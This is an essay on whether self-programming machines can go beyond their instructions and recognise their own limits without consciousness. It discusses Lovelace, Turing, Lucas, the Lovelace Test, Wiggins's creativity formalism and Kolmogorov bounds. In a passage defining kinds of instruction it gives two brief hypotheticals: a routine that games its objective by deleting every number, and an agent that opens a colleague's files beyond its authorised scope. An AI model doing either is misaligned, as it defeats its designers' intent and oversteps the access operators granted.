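# Can machines program themselves beyond their instructions and recognise their own limits without consciousness?

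## The claim, its three parts and the terms it uses

In self-programming, a computer system produces computer programs itself. This has been a goal of artificial intelligence (AI) since the field began. The proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth summer project, quoted in *How Organisms Come to Know the World* (Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman, 2022), set out to find how machines might "improve themselves". Critics have long objected that such a machine explores only the options its designers supplied, and that it cannot notice this because it is not conscious. A famous precursor of this objection is Ada Lovelace's 1843 remark that Charles Babbage's Analytical Engine had no pretensions to originate anything.

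Marvin Minsky, an AI pioneer, described the popular version in *Why People Think Computers Can't*, though he rejected it. On that view, designers build a computer to obey simple commands and then give it programs made of those commands, so it has to obey them, but "without any idea of what's happening".

The philosopher J. R. Lucas gave a much fuller version of the claim in *Minds, Machines and Goedel* (1961). He argued that a machine has finitely many components and therefore only a definite number of types of operation and of starting assumptions. Adding a randomising device does not help, he argued, because it can only pick among alternatives that the rules already allow. He also argued that machines are "unable to reflect fully on their own performance and powers". To make a machine take its own performance into account, an engineer must add a part, which makes it a different machine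 with a new performance to consider. Lucas held that a conscious being can consider its own performance without an extra part.

Lucas conceded that a complex enough machine might begin to do intelligent things that nobody had programmed into it, but he wrote that it would then cease to be a machine in the relevant sense. If anything that goes beyond its programming stops counting as a machine, then by definition no machine goes beyond its programming, and no experiment could bear on the question.

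### Three claims in one

The objection runs together three claims:

- Confinement claim: a self-programming system can explore only options its designers supplied.
- Blindness claim: such a system cannot recognise its own limits.
- Consciousness claim: lack of consciousness is what causes this blindness.

A simple example shows how they differ. A program writes sorting routines, which are short programs that put a list of numbers in ascending order. Its designers give it four actions: compare two items, swap them, move along the list, and jump to another step. The program combines these actions into routines, times the routines on test lists and keeps the fastest.

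This program is confined in a definite way. A list of *n* different numbers can arrive in *n*! orders, and each comparison at best halves the orders still possible, so any routine that sorts by comparing needs at least log₂(*n*!) comparisons in the worst case, or 22 for ten numbers. Counting sort avoids comparisons by tallying how often each value occurs, but it has to use a value as an address in memory, which none of the four actions does. A few extra lines could record the best result so far, compare it with the bound, and print a warning that the present actions cannot do better. The program would then recognise that particular limit, though it would be as confined as before.

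Suppose instead that the program finds the missing action in a code library its designers have never read. It produces counting sort, but it doesn't check what kind of numbers the lists contain, so it outputs a routine that breaks on fractions. This program is blind to its limits but not confined to what its designers supplied. A defender of the confinement claim can reply that the designers supplied everything in the library by supplying access to it. That may be so, but then "supplied" covers whatever a system can reach, and the claim rules out very little.

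The consciousness claim is harder to separate from the other two because its wording assumes the blindness it explains. It can stand alone only as a general claim that anything must be conscious to recognise its own limits. That version could be true even if machines were neither confined nor blind, provided those machines were conscious. It could also be false while the other two claims were true. For example, the sorting program with its four original actions and no monitoring is both confined and blind, but a few lines of ordinary code remove the blindness.

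Several writers hold one part without the others. Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, defends confinement. He argues that an algorithm is bound by instructions, input data and a computational environment that all come from outside it, and that it has a single frame for its world and cannot switch to another. But he bases this on a difference between algorithms and living things. Organisms build and maintain themselves, and so have goals of their own. Even a bacterium has such goals, and Jaeger says that this requires no cognition or intention. He also denies that algorithms can become conscious, but he treats this as a consequence of their lack of agency, not its cause. He was still defending the divide between organisms and machines in 2026, in *Agency and the Cyborg Myth*, an episode of the podcast Brain Inspired.

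Roli and colleagues base their earlier paper on affordances, the opportunities and obstacles that things present to an agent with goals. They argue that nobody can list all the uses of an object in advance, so no algorithm can find the new ones. They add that their use of the word "choice" for how an organism selects among actions does not imply consciousness. SciTechDaily's *Why AI May Never Reach Human Intelligence* reports a similar conclusion from the computer scientist Peter Denning, who bases his argument on tacit knowledge, the know-how that people have but cannot put into symbols. He argues that designers cannot give a machine this knowledge because they cannot encode it.

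Others also argue separately that AI systems cannot recognise their own limits, without basing the argument on conscious experience. In *Bridging the Gap*, Amiri Golilarz, Penchala and Rahimi (2025) describe the failures of current AI as "systematically invisible to the system itself". They attribute this to missing machinery for monitoring and propose a new architecture. Their argument is conceptual and needs checking against what current models do. Financial Express' *The ceiling problem* reports a different explanation by Vishal and Varin Sikka. They argue that a transformer, the network design behind most current language models, performs a finite amount of computation for each response. When a task requires more, the model can neither complete it reliably nor check the work.

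Writers such as the computer scientist Subhash Kak supply the link to consciousness. In *The Limits to Machine Consciousness*, Kak (2017) treats subjective awareness as fundamental to self-reflection and review, and argues that no computation can produce that awareness. Pope Leo XIV makes a similar inference in the encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas*, as quoted in The Intrinsic Perspective's *Don't dethrone consciousness!*. He says that AI systems "do not understand what they produce" because they lack the perspective that comes with feeling and relationships. Erik Hoel, who wrote the essay, accepts the Pope's premise that the systems have no experience but rejects the inference that they have no understanding. He argues that one can accept that the systems have these capabilities and still deny that they are conscious.

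The logician Selmer Bringsjord told Scientific American's *Machine Self-awareness* that animals seem locked in an "eternally fixed cognitive prison" from which people can release themselves. If many animals are conscious, as is widely believed, his view implies that consciousness is not enough to escape that prison. This is a problem for the idea that consciousness would free a machine.

### What self-programming means

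Much of the dispute is about how much a machine must decide for itself before it counts as programming itself. *Approaches and Assumptions of Self-Programming in Achieving Artificial General Intelligence* (Thórisson, Nivel and colleagues, 2012) offers a working definition. At any moment, a system has a finite, constant set *A* of primitive actions, and a program is a structure of these actions. Self-programming is a process that takes *A* and a goal as input and outputs a program that is expected to satisfy the goal. Designers provide the principles for creating programs in advance, and the system works out the details at runtime from its experience.

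In the sorting example, *A* has four members. The principles are the rules for stringing actions together and for keeping the fast results, and the details are whichever routine the program produces. Although *A* is finite, its four actions can form about a trillion different sequences of twenty steps (4²⁰). A search procedure's search space is the set of all candidates it could in principle produce. The designers of the sorting program fixed that space after examining at most a tiny part of it.

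Thórisson and colleagues distinguish three levels, according to how deep the process reaches:

- At level one, a system composes programs only from the actions in *A*. The original sorting program works here.
- At level two, it also makes new primitives. It might package the merging of two sorted lists as a single action and build with that from then on.
- At level three, it can change the principles themselves, for example by replacing trial and error with a rule that splits every list in half and sorts the halves.

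Level two is a smaller step than it sounds, because the definition relates actions to a given layer of the machine, and one action on a higher layer can be a whole program on the layer below. In the example, merging is convenient and speeds up search, but the four actions could already express everything it does. Using a value as an address would add something they could not express.

Some program also has to carry out the changes at level three. Another program might change that one in turn, but the regress eventually stops at some level, according to the paper that gives the definition. This lends some support to defenders of confinement, since some part of the system always does the rewriting without being rewritten itself. How much support it lends depends on what the unchanging part rules out. A fixed rule that permits only swaps of neighbouring items is very restrictive, while one that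 permits any program in a general-purpose language excludes hardly anything. The same paper does not treat depth as a benefit in itself, because a self-programming system has more ways to go wrong than a conventional one and may well do worse without good principles to guide it.

### Learned systems

The 2012 definition leaves out most machine learning, because adjusting some of a program's parameters changes what the program does but does not compose a program from actions. Reinforcement learning is an exception, because the policy it produces, a rule for choosing actions, counts as a program. Today critics mostly describe learned systems as confined to their instructions and blind to their limits. Jaeger writes about language models, as do Amiri Golilarz and colleagues, so a discussion that kept to the strict definition would leave out the machines people are arguing about. Language models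 also write code on request. A model that assembles a routine from the commands of a programming language, runs it and revises it in light of the result is doing roughly what the definition describes, however its earlier training is classified.

A learned system is a program whose behaviour depends on parameters set by training on data or reward. The parameters are numbers, often billions of them, and the hand-written code around them mostly multiplies and adds. A learned sorter need not contain any code for swapping items. In training, its designers show it thousands of jumbled lists, each with the sorted version. After each batch, an algorithm measures the error in the outputs and adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce it. In reinforcement learning, the designers supply a score instead of right answers. The system receives a reward when an attempt sorts the list quickly, and the algorithm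 makes the choices that led to high rewards more likely.

The computer scientist Mark Humphrys places these methods on a scale that starts with programs designed entirely by hand, where people "have to imagine every design". The scale then moves to programs that search a space of solutions, then to learning from worked examples, and then to learning from occasional rewards. Each step leaves less of the solution for a person to think of beforehand.

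A foundation model is a large model that is trained on broad data and used as a component in many systems. Large language models are the most familiar kind. By itself, a foundation model turns an input into an output. The scaffold is the ordinary code, prompts and tools that turn the model into an agent, a system that acts over many steps. In a present-day version of the sorting program, a foundation model generates a routine, and the scaffold runs it on test lists, returns the error messages to the model and stops after a hundred attempts. Some agents also rewrite their own scaffolds.

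### What a machine's instructions are

With this vocabulary in place, "beyond its instructions" turns out to have at least five meanings.

The *code* is the text that runs. A machine never goes beyond its code, but this is trivially true because a processor executes whatever instructions are in its memory. Those can include instructions the machine wrote a second ago, so we can't conclude from this whether a machine is confined to the instructions it was given.

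The *specification* is what the designers state or intend the system to do. The sorting program is meant to return the same numbers in ascending order. Code can depart from its specification without any malfunction. Thórisson and colleagues do not count tools that translate a specification into code as self-programming, because the specification already contains everything the resulting program may do.

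The *training data* are the examples a system learns from. If the designers of the learned sorter showed it only lists of up to twenty numbers, a correct answer on a list of fifty goes beyond the data but stays within the specification.

The *objective* is the quantity that training or search increases. Suppose a routine is scored only on its speed and on whether its output is in ascending order. A routine that deletes every number fully satisfies this objective, because it is very fast and an empty list is never out of order, but it violates the specification.

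The *authorised scope of action* is what the operators permit the system to access and use, such as a particular folder, certain tools and one hour of computing time. *Understanding AI’s limits*, a newspaper column by Ng and Ng, points out that access permissions, memory settings and retrieval tools belong to the product around a model, not the model itself. A sorting agent that opens a colleague's files to find a faster routine has exceeded its authorised scope, though it may still be pursuing its objective.

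Jaeger's list of what binds an algorithm mixes several of these, as does much of the debate. A machine can surprise its designers in one of these respects and still follow its instructions exactly in the other four.

### Kinds of limit

"Its own limits" can mean that a system lacks information, lacks an ability or cannot prove something. The sorting program may lack information on whether its users' lists arrive nearly sorted, which would affect the choice of routine. A sample of those lists would provide that information. If the program can only compare numbers, it lacks the ability to sort every list of ten in fewer than 22 comparisons. More information about the lists will not change that, though a new operation might. The program may also have written a routine that is correct on every possible list but be unable to prove it.

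Writers who call machines blind have different limits in mind. Amiri Golilarz and colleagues mean the first two. They say current systems do not register when they need more information and do not distinguish the domains they are competent in from those they are unprepared for. The Sikkas' ceiling is a limit of ability, while Lucas means a limit on proof. A theorem by the logician Kurt Gödel shows that a consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency, and Lucas concluded that a consistent machine cannot produce as true the statement that it is consistent. A model that reliably declines questions it would get wrong is therefore evidence against the claim by Amiri Golilarz and colleagues, but not against Lucas's. Gödel's theorem also gives no reason to think that a machine cannot tell when it needs more data.

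### Conscious in which sense

Phenomenal consciousness is subjective experience. A state is conscious in this sense if there is something it is like to be in it. In *Three reasons why AI is not conscious and perhaps never will be*, Seth, Block and Tononi (2026) describe phenomenal consciousness as what goes away in dreamless sleep or under general anaesthesia and returns on waking or in dreams (reprinted in Science and Culture's *Common Sense from a Prestige Science Journal?*, 2026). They distinguish it from intelligence, which they take to be a matter of doing things.

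Access consciousness is Ned Block's term for the availability of information for reasoning, report and the control of action. Global workspace theories describe something similar. The Federal's *Why ChatGPT isn’t conscious* summarises them as proposing a bottleneck with limited capacity, which collects information from all parts of the brain and makes a selection of it globally available.

Metacognition is the monitoring and control of one's own cognitive processes. Its definition is functional and leaves open whether any experience goes with it.

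The sorting program can have some of these without the others. Suppose one module counts failed attempts and switches method after fifty. That is a very modest form of metacognition. The rest of the program cannot use the count if it is available only inside the module. But if the part that writes reports and the part that plans the next search can both read it, the count has something like the availability that access consciousness requires. None of this settles whether there is anything it is like to be the program when the fiftieth attempt fails.

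Recognising a limit appears to be a metacognitive task. Thórisson and colleagues write that a generally intelligent system must be "self-aware" about its resources and about how well its knowledge fits the problem, by which they mean that it must represent these things to choose sensible sub-goals. Kak uses "awareness" to mean phenomenal consciousness, or subjective experience, which he thinks machines lack. He accepts that a robot can navigate without awareness, using an inner map that includes itself, and he regards the global workspace as a rough imitation of some brain functions that does not explain the origin of consciousness. He therefore needs to explain what subjective experience adds to recognising a limit if a system already has such a map, monitors itself and reports the results.

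Researchers disagree about whether any present machine has experience. In *The illusion of conscious AI*, Seth cites an estimate by Kyle Fish, who works on AI welfare at Anthropic, that there is a 15 per cent chance current chatbots are conscious. Seth thinks real artificial consciousness is far less likely than that on current trajectories, but does not rule it out.

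## Whether a program can originate anything

People who hold the confinement claim often cite Lovelace for the view that a computer can only do what its programmers tell it to do, but what she wrote was narrower. Her remark appears in the last of the notes, lettered A to G, that she added to her translation of an article by L. F. Menabrea, a military engineer from Turin. The translation, published in 1843, was about the Analytical Engine, the general-purpose mechanical computer that Babbage had designed.

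### What Lovelace wrote

Lovelace begins Note G of *Notes by the Translator* by warning against exaggerating the engine's powers. She observes that people tend to overrate a new thing, then undervalue it once they find that they went too far. She writes that the engine "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and can do "whatever we know how to order it to perform". It can follow mathematical analysis but cannot anticipate any analytical relations or truths. Its role is to help people make available what they already know.

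How much this rules out depends on what "acquainted with" covers. Elsewhere in the notes, Lovelace said that the engine could solve a formula nobody had worked out before, as long as somebody knew the series of operations. People could even invent arbitrary laws for series and get numerical results they would not otherwise have thought of obtaining, though she expected little from this beyond "philosophical amusement". In Note A she suggested that the engine might compose elaborate music of any length, if someone could express the relations of pitched sounds in a form it could work on. So Lovelace accepted that the engine could produce results nobody had in mind, but denied that it would find the method for itself.

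Her worked example in Note G, a procedure for computing the Bernoulli numbers (a sequence of fractions common in mathematical analysis), fits this reading. The orders specify every step, including which of two paths to follow at certain points depending on whether a result is zero, and the engine calculates the values.

She was writing about a single design and did not discuss machines that change their own orders. She also did not mention surprise or consciousness. She thought that only building and using the engine would settle, to everyone's satisfaction, whether it could follow analysis in its whole extent.

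### Turing's two replies

*Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) points out in a footnote that Lovelace's sentence does not contain the word "only". Turing agreed with the physicist Douglas Hartree that she had not ruled out a machine that learns, but had no reason to expect one from the evidence available to her. He added that the Analytical Engine was a universal digital computer, so with enough storage and speed it could mimic any other digital computer. If any of them can originate something, the Engine could have too.

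Turing first replied by recasting the objection as the claim that a machine can never take us by surprise. He wrote that machines surprised him very often, largely because he did his calculations in a hurry and forgot what he had assumed. He expected critics to say that such surprises come from a creative act by the person surprised. He answered that being surprised by a man or a book takes just as much of a creative act.

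The anecdote is weak evidence, because even a thermometer can surprise someone who guessed the temperature carelessly. Turing makes a much better point when he attributes the objection to the assumption that a mind grasps all the consequences of a fact as soon as it learns the fact. Anyone who argues that by supplying the rules, the designers also supplied the results relies on this false assumption.

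Delacroix (2021), in *Computing Machinery, Surprise and Originality*, objects that surprise is neither necessary nor sufficient for originating something. A rainbow may surprise her, while a friend's original theorem may not. She separates trivial surprises, which arise because people can store and process only so much, from those that make people revise their understanding of something. Her main case is "move 37" by AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. Experts had not considered the move before, and it changed how they understood the game. Delacroix calls the move "generative" but not original, because AlphaGo chose one legal move out of a vast number and the experts did the originating when they saw what it implied. On her account, originating something requires interpreting a shared web of expectations and challenging it while remaining intelligible to others.

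She is right about surprise, but her account of originality is harder to accept. She holds that originality lies in the endeavour, whether or not it succeeds, which seems to deny originality to a mathematician who stumbles on a new theorem during a routine calculation. She also argues that AlphaGo only made available what experts already knew, because they knew the rules of Go. This looks like the assumption Turing warned against. The experts knew the rules but not how good move 37 was. The confinement claim depends on whether anyone had supplied that option, and a program could find an option nobody supplied without any interpretive effort. Her judgement that machines lack the necessary interpretive abilities also predates current language models, so it would need new evidence.

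Turing's other reply is that a machine can learn. He proposed writing a program that simulates a child's mind and then educating it, partly through rewards and punishments. Its teacher would often know very little about what was going on inside it. Turing saw that the idea of a learning machine might seem paradoxical, since a machine's rules are supposed to describe how it will react whatever happens to it. He replied that those rules stay fixed, and that learning changes only other rules, which hold for a limited time.

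Lovelace limited the engine to what "we know how to order", and a learning machine can exceed that limit. Its programmer knows how to order the learning but may have no idea how to order the behaviour that results. Designers who had never thought of a sorting method could still train a program to sort, provided they could recognise a sorted list. The rules for learning never change, which someone could cite as evidence that the program is still confined to its instructions, but the same rules allow many kinds of training and do not determine the behaviour without it.

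Darren Abramson argues in *Turing's Responses to Two Objections* (2008) that learning machines mattered to Turing as an answer to Lovelace, not to the mathematical objection, which concerns what machines cannot prove. In *Descartes' influence on Turing* (2011), he restates the condition he finds in Turing's reply, that a computer thinks only if its behaviour is unpredictable even to someone who has its program. Part of his evidence is Turing's 1951 remark that arranging a machine's experiences so that its structure builds up into a form planned in advance would be "a gross form of cheating", almost on a par with hiding a man inside the machine. On this reading, learning is not enough for originality, because if a teacher fixes the result beforehand, the teacher has originated it.

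Abramson uses an example to explain why the condition must mention access to the program. Suppose a composer writes an algorithm that outputs the symphonies she wrote earlier in her career, then dies without telling anyone how it works. Nobody can predict the music, but the machine did not originate it.

It is hard to say what "unpredictable" means for someone who does have the program. Abramson appeals to Turing's 1936 mathematical work, which implies that some computers are unpredictable even to people who know how they work. That result concerns what a program will ever do in a run with no fixed end. But anyone with the program, its input and enough time can trace a finite run step by step. For a symphony or a sorting routine, then, unpredictability can only mean that predicting the output takes about as much work as producing it.

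A device with a truly random component is also unpredictable, so it meets Abramson's condition even if it only prints noise. This does not refute Abramson, because he offers the condition as necessary for thought, not sufficient, but a full account of origination would need something more. In a 1951 broadcast that both Abramson and Delacroix quote, Turing said he would credit a machine with originating something if it did something "interesting which we had not anticipated", though he did not say what makes a result interesting.

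### The Lovelace Test

Selmer Bringsjord, Paul Bello and David Ferrucci turned a similar condition into a test. In *Creativity, the Turing test, and the (better) Lovelace test* (2001) they complain that the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in typed conversation, encourages programmers to build tricks. Their replacement concerns an artificial agent, something it produces, and the person who designed it. The agent passes if it meets these conditions:

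- It produces an output.
- The output comes from processes the agent can repeat, and not from a fluke hardware error.
- The designer, or anyone with the designer's knowledge and resources, cannot explain how the agent produced the output.

The output might be a story, a proof or a sorting routine. According to R&D World's account of the test, it must also be valuable, novel and surprising. The repeatability requirement excludes a program that prints a good line of verse because an electrical fault corrupted its memory. The agent need not print the same line again, but the line has to come from the way the agent works.

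The test depends mainly on whether the programmer can explain the result. In Abramson's example, the composer's death does not help her machine pass, because someone who knew what she knew could easily explain the symphonies. Lifeboat Foundation's *Machines with Minds?* notes that programs often produce results nobody anticipated, and that the test is whether the programmer cannot explain them on looking back. The sorting program with four actions fails because its designers, though they may not have expected a particular routine, can read the record of trials and timings and see how it arose.

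A modern neural network seems to pass this test easily. The designers of the learned sorter cannot explain why its parameters sort a particular list correctly, and the result is repeatable and not caused by a hardware fault. But a network's mistakes pass too. If an image classifier labels a photograph of a bus as a bird, its designers may be equally unable to explain why, and nobody would call the label creative.

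Bringsjord discussed the test with Robert J. Marks, who directs the Walter Bradley Center, in a podcast that Mind Matters (2020) transcribed in part. Defenders of the test like them could answer that a network isn't creative just because its workings are opaque. Its designers know its architecture, its training data and the procedure that set its parameters. That explains how the network produced its output, even though nobody can follow the arithmetic in detail.

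This keeps the misfiring classifier from passing, but if a general account of that sort counts as an explanation, no machine can ever pass, because engineers will have one for anything they build and train. If the designers have to explain why the network produced this output and not another, many networks pass. The result therefore depends on what counts as an explanation, which the test does not specify. R&D World reports a related complaint from the computer scientist Mark Riedl, that the original test has no clear or measurable parameters. In his version, Lovelace 2.0, an evaluator works with defined constraints and does not have to judge whether the result is surprising.

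If origination depends on what observers cannot explain, then whether a program originated something can also change as they learn more. Suppose researchers find a way to read a network's parameters next year and use it to explain a poem the network wrote this year. The network would no longer count as having originated the poem, although neither the poem nor the process that produced it had changed. Few people would call a poet unoriginal because neuroscientists had come to understand her brain. A better account of origination would describe the process and not depend on how much observers know.

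### Exploring a space and transforming it

The cognitive scientist Margaret Boden offered an account of this kind in her 1990 book *The Creative Mind*. *A preliminary framework for description, analysis and comparison of creative systems* (Wiggins, 2006) summarises her view of creative work as finding ideas in a conceptual space, a range of possibilities defined by rules. Exploratory creativity finds new ideas within the space. Transformational creativity changes the rules so that previously impossible ideas become possible. One of her examples is August Kekulé's discovery of the benzene ring, which let chemists propose rings of carbon atoms as well as chains. Boden also distinguishes ideas that are new in history from ideas that are new only to the person who has them. A program that rediscovered a standard sorting method by itself would be creative in the personal sense.

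Boden ranks transformation above exploration. Wiggins, a researcher in computational creativity, set out to make her account precise, and his version makes it hard to sustain a form of the confinement claim that her distinction suggests, in which machines explore and people transform.

He starts with a universe *U* that contains all possible concepts, finished or partial, including an empty concept, ⊤. Three sets of rules operate on it:

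- *R* determines which members of *U* belong to the conceptual space *C*.
- *T* is the technique for traversing the space, which leads from concepts already in hand to others.
- *E* evaluates concepts.

All these rules are strings in a language *L*. An interpreter, written ⟦·⟧, turns a set of rules into a function that gives each concept a score from 0 to 1, and a score of at least 0.5 counts as a yes. The conceptual space is therefore *C* = ⟦*R*⟧(*U*). A further interpreter applies the technique. It takes an ordered collection of concepts and returns the next one:

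*c*ₒᵤₜ = ⟨⟨*R*, *T*, *E*⟩⟩(*c*ᵢₙ)

A creator starts from the empty concept and applies this step repeatedly. It can reach exactly what appears at some stage of this process.

In Wiggins's reading, Boden had blurred the difference between *R* and *T*. He illustrates the difference with an expert organist and a beginner who both harmonise a tune in the style of Bach. They follow the same rules of style but use different techniques, so the beginner may be unable to reach some harmonisations that the rules allow. In the sorting example, *U* could be every program the machine can run. *R* admits only programs made from the four actions, *T* is trial and error, and *E* favours routines that are correct and fast.

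Transformation then means changing *R* or *T*. Both are strings in *L*, so whoever changes them is looking for other strings in *L*. Wiggins treats *L* itself as the universe, adds a meta-language *L*ᴸ for writing rules about rules, and reuses the same machinery:

- Exploring: ⟨*U*, *L*, ⟦·⟧, ⟨⟨·,·,·⟩⟩, *R*, *T*, *E*⟩
- Transforming: ⟨*L*, *L*ᴸ, ⟦·⟧, ⟨⟨·,·,·⟩⟩, *R*ᴸ, *T*ᴸ, *E*ᴸ⟩

The two have the same form, so he concludes that transformation is exploration one level up. A change of rules has value if it makes available at least one new concept that is valuable under *E*. For the sorting program, replacing trial and error with a rule that splits every list in half changes *T*, while adding the action that uses a value as an address changes *R*.

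If Wiggins is right, a machine that can search can also transform, provided its own rules are in a form it can search. He also doubts that transformation is always the greater achievement, because a change of rules might admit a single dull idea, while exploration might turn up something extremely hard to find. Defenders of confinement can rightly reply that the new rules were in *L* all along, but in his framework the same is true of human creators.

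One of Wiggins's requirements sounds like the consciousness claim. He says that a creator has to be "in some sense aware" of its rules to transform them, and he calls this self-awareness. He says it gives the creator the ability to formalise its own *R* and *T* in the meta-language. A program that stores its rules as data it can read and rewrite has at least that ability, and Wiggins does not mention experience in his definition.

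### Registering that a space is exhausted

The framework is also relevant to the blindness claim. Wiggins defines three forms of "uninspiration", his term for a system's failure to find anything of value. The sorting cases in the table assume lists of ten different whole numbers.

| Form | Definition | Sorting example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopeless | Nothing in *U* has value | The routine must leave a list in ascending and descending order at once | The designer has to step in |
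| Conceptual | Nothing in *C* has value | The routine must need fewer than 22 comparisons, using only the four actions | Change *R* or *E* |
| Generative | Nothing the system can reach has value | A routine with 22 comparisons exists, but *T* only tries comparing neighbours and swapping them | Usually change *T* |

In the generative case, a reversed list of ten items has 45 pairs in the wrong order. Each swap of neighbours corrects one pair and requires a comparison, so no routine that sorts by swapping neighbours can sort the list with only 22 comparisons. In the conceptual case, the limit is the log₂(*n*!) bound, which counting sort avoids.

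All three conditions look alike while the program is running, since each produces a long series of worthless results. The program cannot determine which condition holds by counting failures. It needs either a proof or a complete search, which is possible only if the space is finite and small enough. The bound is such a proof, so a program that checks the demand against it can stop searching. Wiggins expects that designers could prove some of these properties in advance and that systems could usefully detect others as they run.

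Detecting the problem is easier than solving it. Wiggins leaves open how a system should change *R*. To repair *T*, the system needs a valuable concept to aim at, and he sees no clear way for it to pick one automatically except at random or with help from an "oracle", which might be a systematic search or a human user.

Sometimes the technique leads outside the space by itself, which Wiggins calls aberration. For example, the version of the sorting program that borrowed an action from a code library produced counting sort, which its original *R* did not admit. Wiggins recommends revising *R* to admit any valuable results found outside the space, or changing the technique if none are valuable.

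### What "supplied" can mean

With Wiggins's distinctions it is easier to see why the confinement claim can sound both obviously true and plainly false.

If we count everything the system could express as supplied by its designers, the claim is true but trivial. A general-purpose programming language can express every program anyone has written or will write, so designers who include one have "supplied" all of those programs, in the same sense that whoever devised the alphabet supplied every novel. We therefore can't use the claim to show that a particular program is out of a machine's reach, unless the language is very limited, as with the four actions.

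If the designers supplied only what they foresaw, the claim has content, but it is empirical and someone has to check it for each machine. It holds for a program that picks its replies from a table its author wrote out. It fails for any program that produces something its designers did not foresee. AlphaGo seems to be such a program on Delacroix's description of move 37, because she denies that the move was original but does not claim that anybody had thought of it.

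A defender might propose a reading between these two, that the designers supplied whatever the system can reach with its technique, time and memory. This limit is real, as the program that only swaps neighbours shows. But what a system can reach changes when it changes its technique, and in a learned system it also depends on the training data. The designers may not know what the system can reach. Mathematical bounds also limit how much information a fixed program can add to its input, but they apply whether or not anyone foresaw the output.

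Human originality does not clearly escape the dilemma. If "supplied" means expressible, novelists are as confined as any program, because they work with letters and words that other people supplied. *A Framework for Description, Analysis and Comparison of Creative Systems* (Wiggins, 2019) uses its scheme to describe the development of art music by human composers from the tenth century to the twentieth. If "supplied" means foreseen, people do escape, but only because they had no designers to foresee what they would produce. Teachers are the closest thing people have to designers, and Turing asked who could be certain that his original work was not the growth of a seed planted by teaching. He also thought that most human minds resemble an atomic pile too small to sustain a reaction, because an idea presented to them produces on average less than one idea in reply. On that view, origination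 is a matter of degree and is uncommon in people too.

Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman would reject Wiggins's initial assumption of a universe containing every possible concept, because they deny that anyone can list all the uses of an object in advance. If they are right, living things have no complete set of options to be confined to, so the trivial reading does not apply to people. But a robot's designers cannot list all those uses either, so they cannot have given the robot a complete list. To argue that the robot is still confined, Roli and his colleagues need their further premise that an algorithm cannot find unlisted uses because it has no goals of its own. That premise is about agency, and a defender has to argue for it separately from any claim about what the designers supplied.

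## How much a program can add to what it was given

The confinement claim can also be stated mathematically, as a theorem that a program working alone cannot output anything containing much more information than the program itself. This version counts bits, so it avoids the dispute over what designers "supplied". The proof takes only a few lines, but it is harder to say what the theorem implies about machines.

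### The bound

The theorem measures information by Kolmogorov complexity. For a string of bits *x*, *K*(*x*) is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs *x* and then stops. A string of a million zeros has low complexity because a very short program can print it. The results of a million coin flips almost certainly have a complexity of about a million bits, because no program much shorter than the list can print them. The choice of programming language makes little difference, since switching between two general-purpose languages changes *K* by at most a constant that depends on the languages and not on *x* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026, *From Entropy to Epiplexity*).

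Suppose a program *p* has no input and no source of randomness. It may rewrite itself any number of times before it prints *x* and stops.

1. Each state of the machine determines the next. The program's code is part of that state, so this still holds when the program overwrites its own code.
2. The whole run, including every rewritten version, therefore follows from *p*. Anyone who has *p* can obtain *x* by running it again.
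3. So *p* is itself a program that outputs *x*, and the shortest such program cannot be longer than *p*.

Writing |*p*| for the length of *p*, and *c* for the fixed cost of translating *p* into the language used to define *K*, this gives:

*K*(*x*) ≤ |*p*| + *c*

If the program is still running, a description of its memory also has to say when to look. "Run *p* for *t* steps and copy out the memory" is enough. Writing the number *t* in binary takes about log₂ *t* bits, plus a few more to mark where the number ends. The state *s*ₜ after *t* steps therefore satisfies:

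*K*(*s*ₜ) ≤ |*p*| + log₂ *t* + 2 log₂ log₂ *t* + *c*

For a 1,000-bit program that has run for a million steps, log₂ *t* is about 20 and the next term is about 9, so the complexity of its memory is at most about 1,030 bits plus the constant. This holds even if the program has rewritten itself thousands of times and filled a million cells with what looks like noise. Running it ten times as long would raise the limit by three or four bits.

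The logarithmic term is small, but the bound would be false without it. In the mailing-list post *Re: Is there a model for RSI?* (RSI is recursive self-improvement), McCabe (2008) quotes an example from Peter de Blanc. A machine builds a copy of itself that differs only in having a model number one higher, and the copy does the same. This produces infinitely many different machines, but only finitely many programs are shorter than any given length, so the complexity of the machines must eventually exceed every limit. Yet the millionth machine needs only about 20 bits more than the first, and differs from it only in its model number.

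### What the bound leaves open

Anything that enters from outside raises the limit. If a program reads data, the limit rises by the complexity of the data, so a 1,000-bit program that reads a million-bit file can output something with a complexity of about 1,001,000 bits. A coin flip, or a yes-or-no answer from a user or a measuring instrument, can add at most one bit. According to *Semi-Countable Sets and their Application to Search Problems* (Adriaans, 2019), a machine that flips coins can generate *c* bits of information in *c* steps, while one that only counts needs at least 2ᶜ steps. Lucas was therefore wrong if he meant that a randomising device adds nothing, though its output is noise until something selects from it.

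For a closed program, the bound rules out only outputs that have no short description. A city's telephone directory has none, so a closed 1,000-bit program cannot print it. Such a program can still print an excellent sorting routine by testing routines in alphabetical order until it finds one that sorts every list of ten with at most 22 comparisons, because those instructions are themselves a short description of the routine. The same method works for any answer that a short program could recognise, however long the search takes.

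The bound also restricts only what a program can single out without help, not everything it generates. A tiny program can list every string of a million bits, although almost all of them are far more complex than the program. *Complexity and Intelligence*, an essay on self-improving machines, makes the same point about a simulated universe. The laws of physics might fit into a few hundred bits, but a description of one planet must also include its location in the universe, which could take vastly more.

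The essay uses another example to separate complexity from ability. A program runs an evolutionary tournament among 10⁴⁴ simulated organisms and prints the winner. However intricate the winner is, its Kolmogorov complexity is no greater than that of the program that specified the tournament. A few million random changes to the winner's genes would raise its complexity enormously and presumably kill it. Since random damage raises Kolmogorov complexity and a long history of selection does not, a limit on that measure does not limit how capable a program can become.

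AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo, learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games. The rules and the learning algorithm are both short, yet Finzi and colleagues point out that the trained system played better than any human and stored megabytes of information in its parameters. By the Kolmogorov measure, almost none of that information was new. A program for perfect play would also be short, since it only has to follow every line of play to the end of the game and choose the best, but nobody could finish running it.

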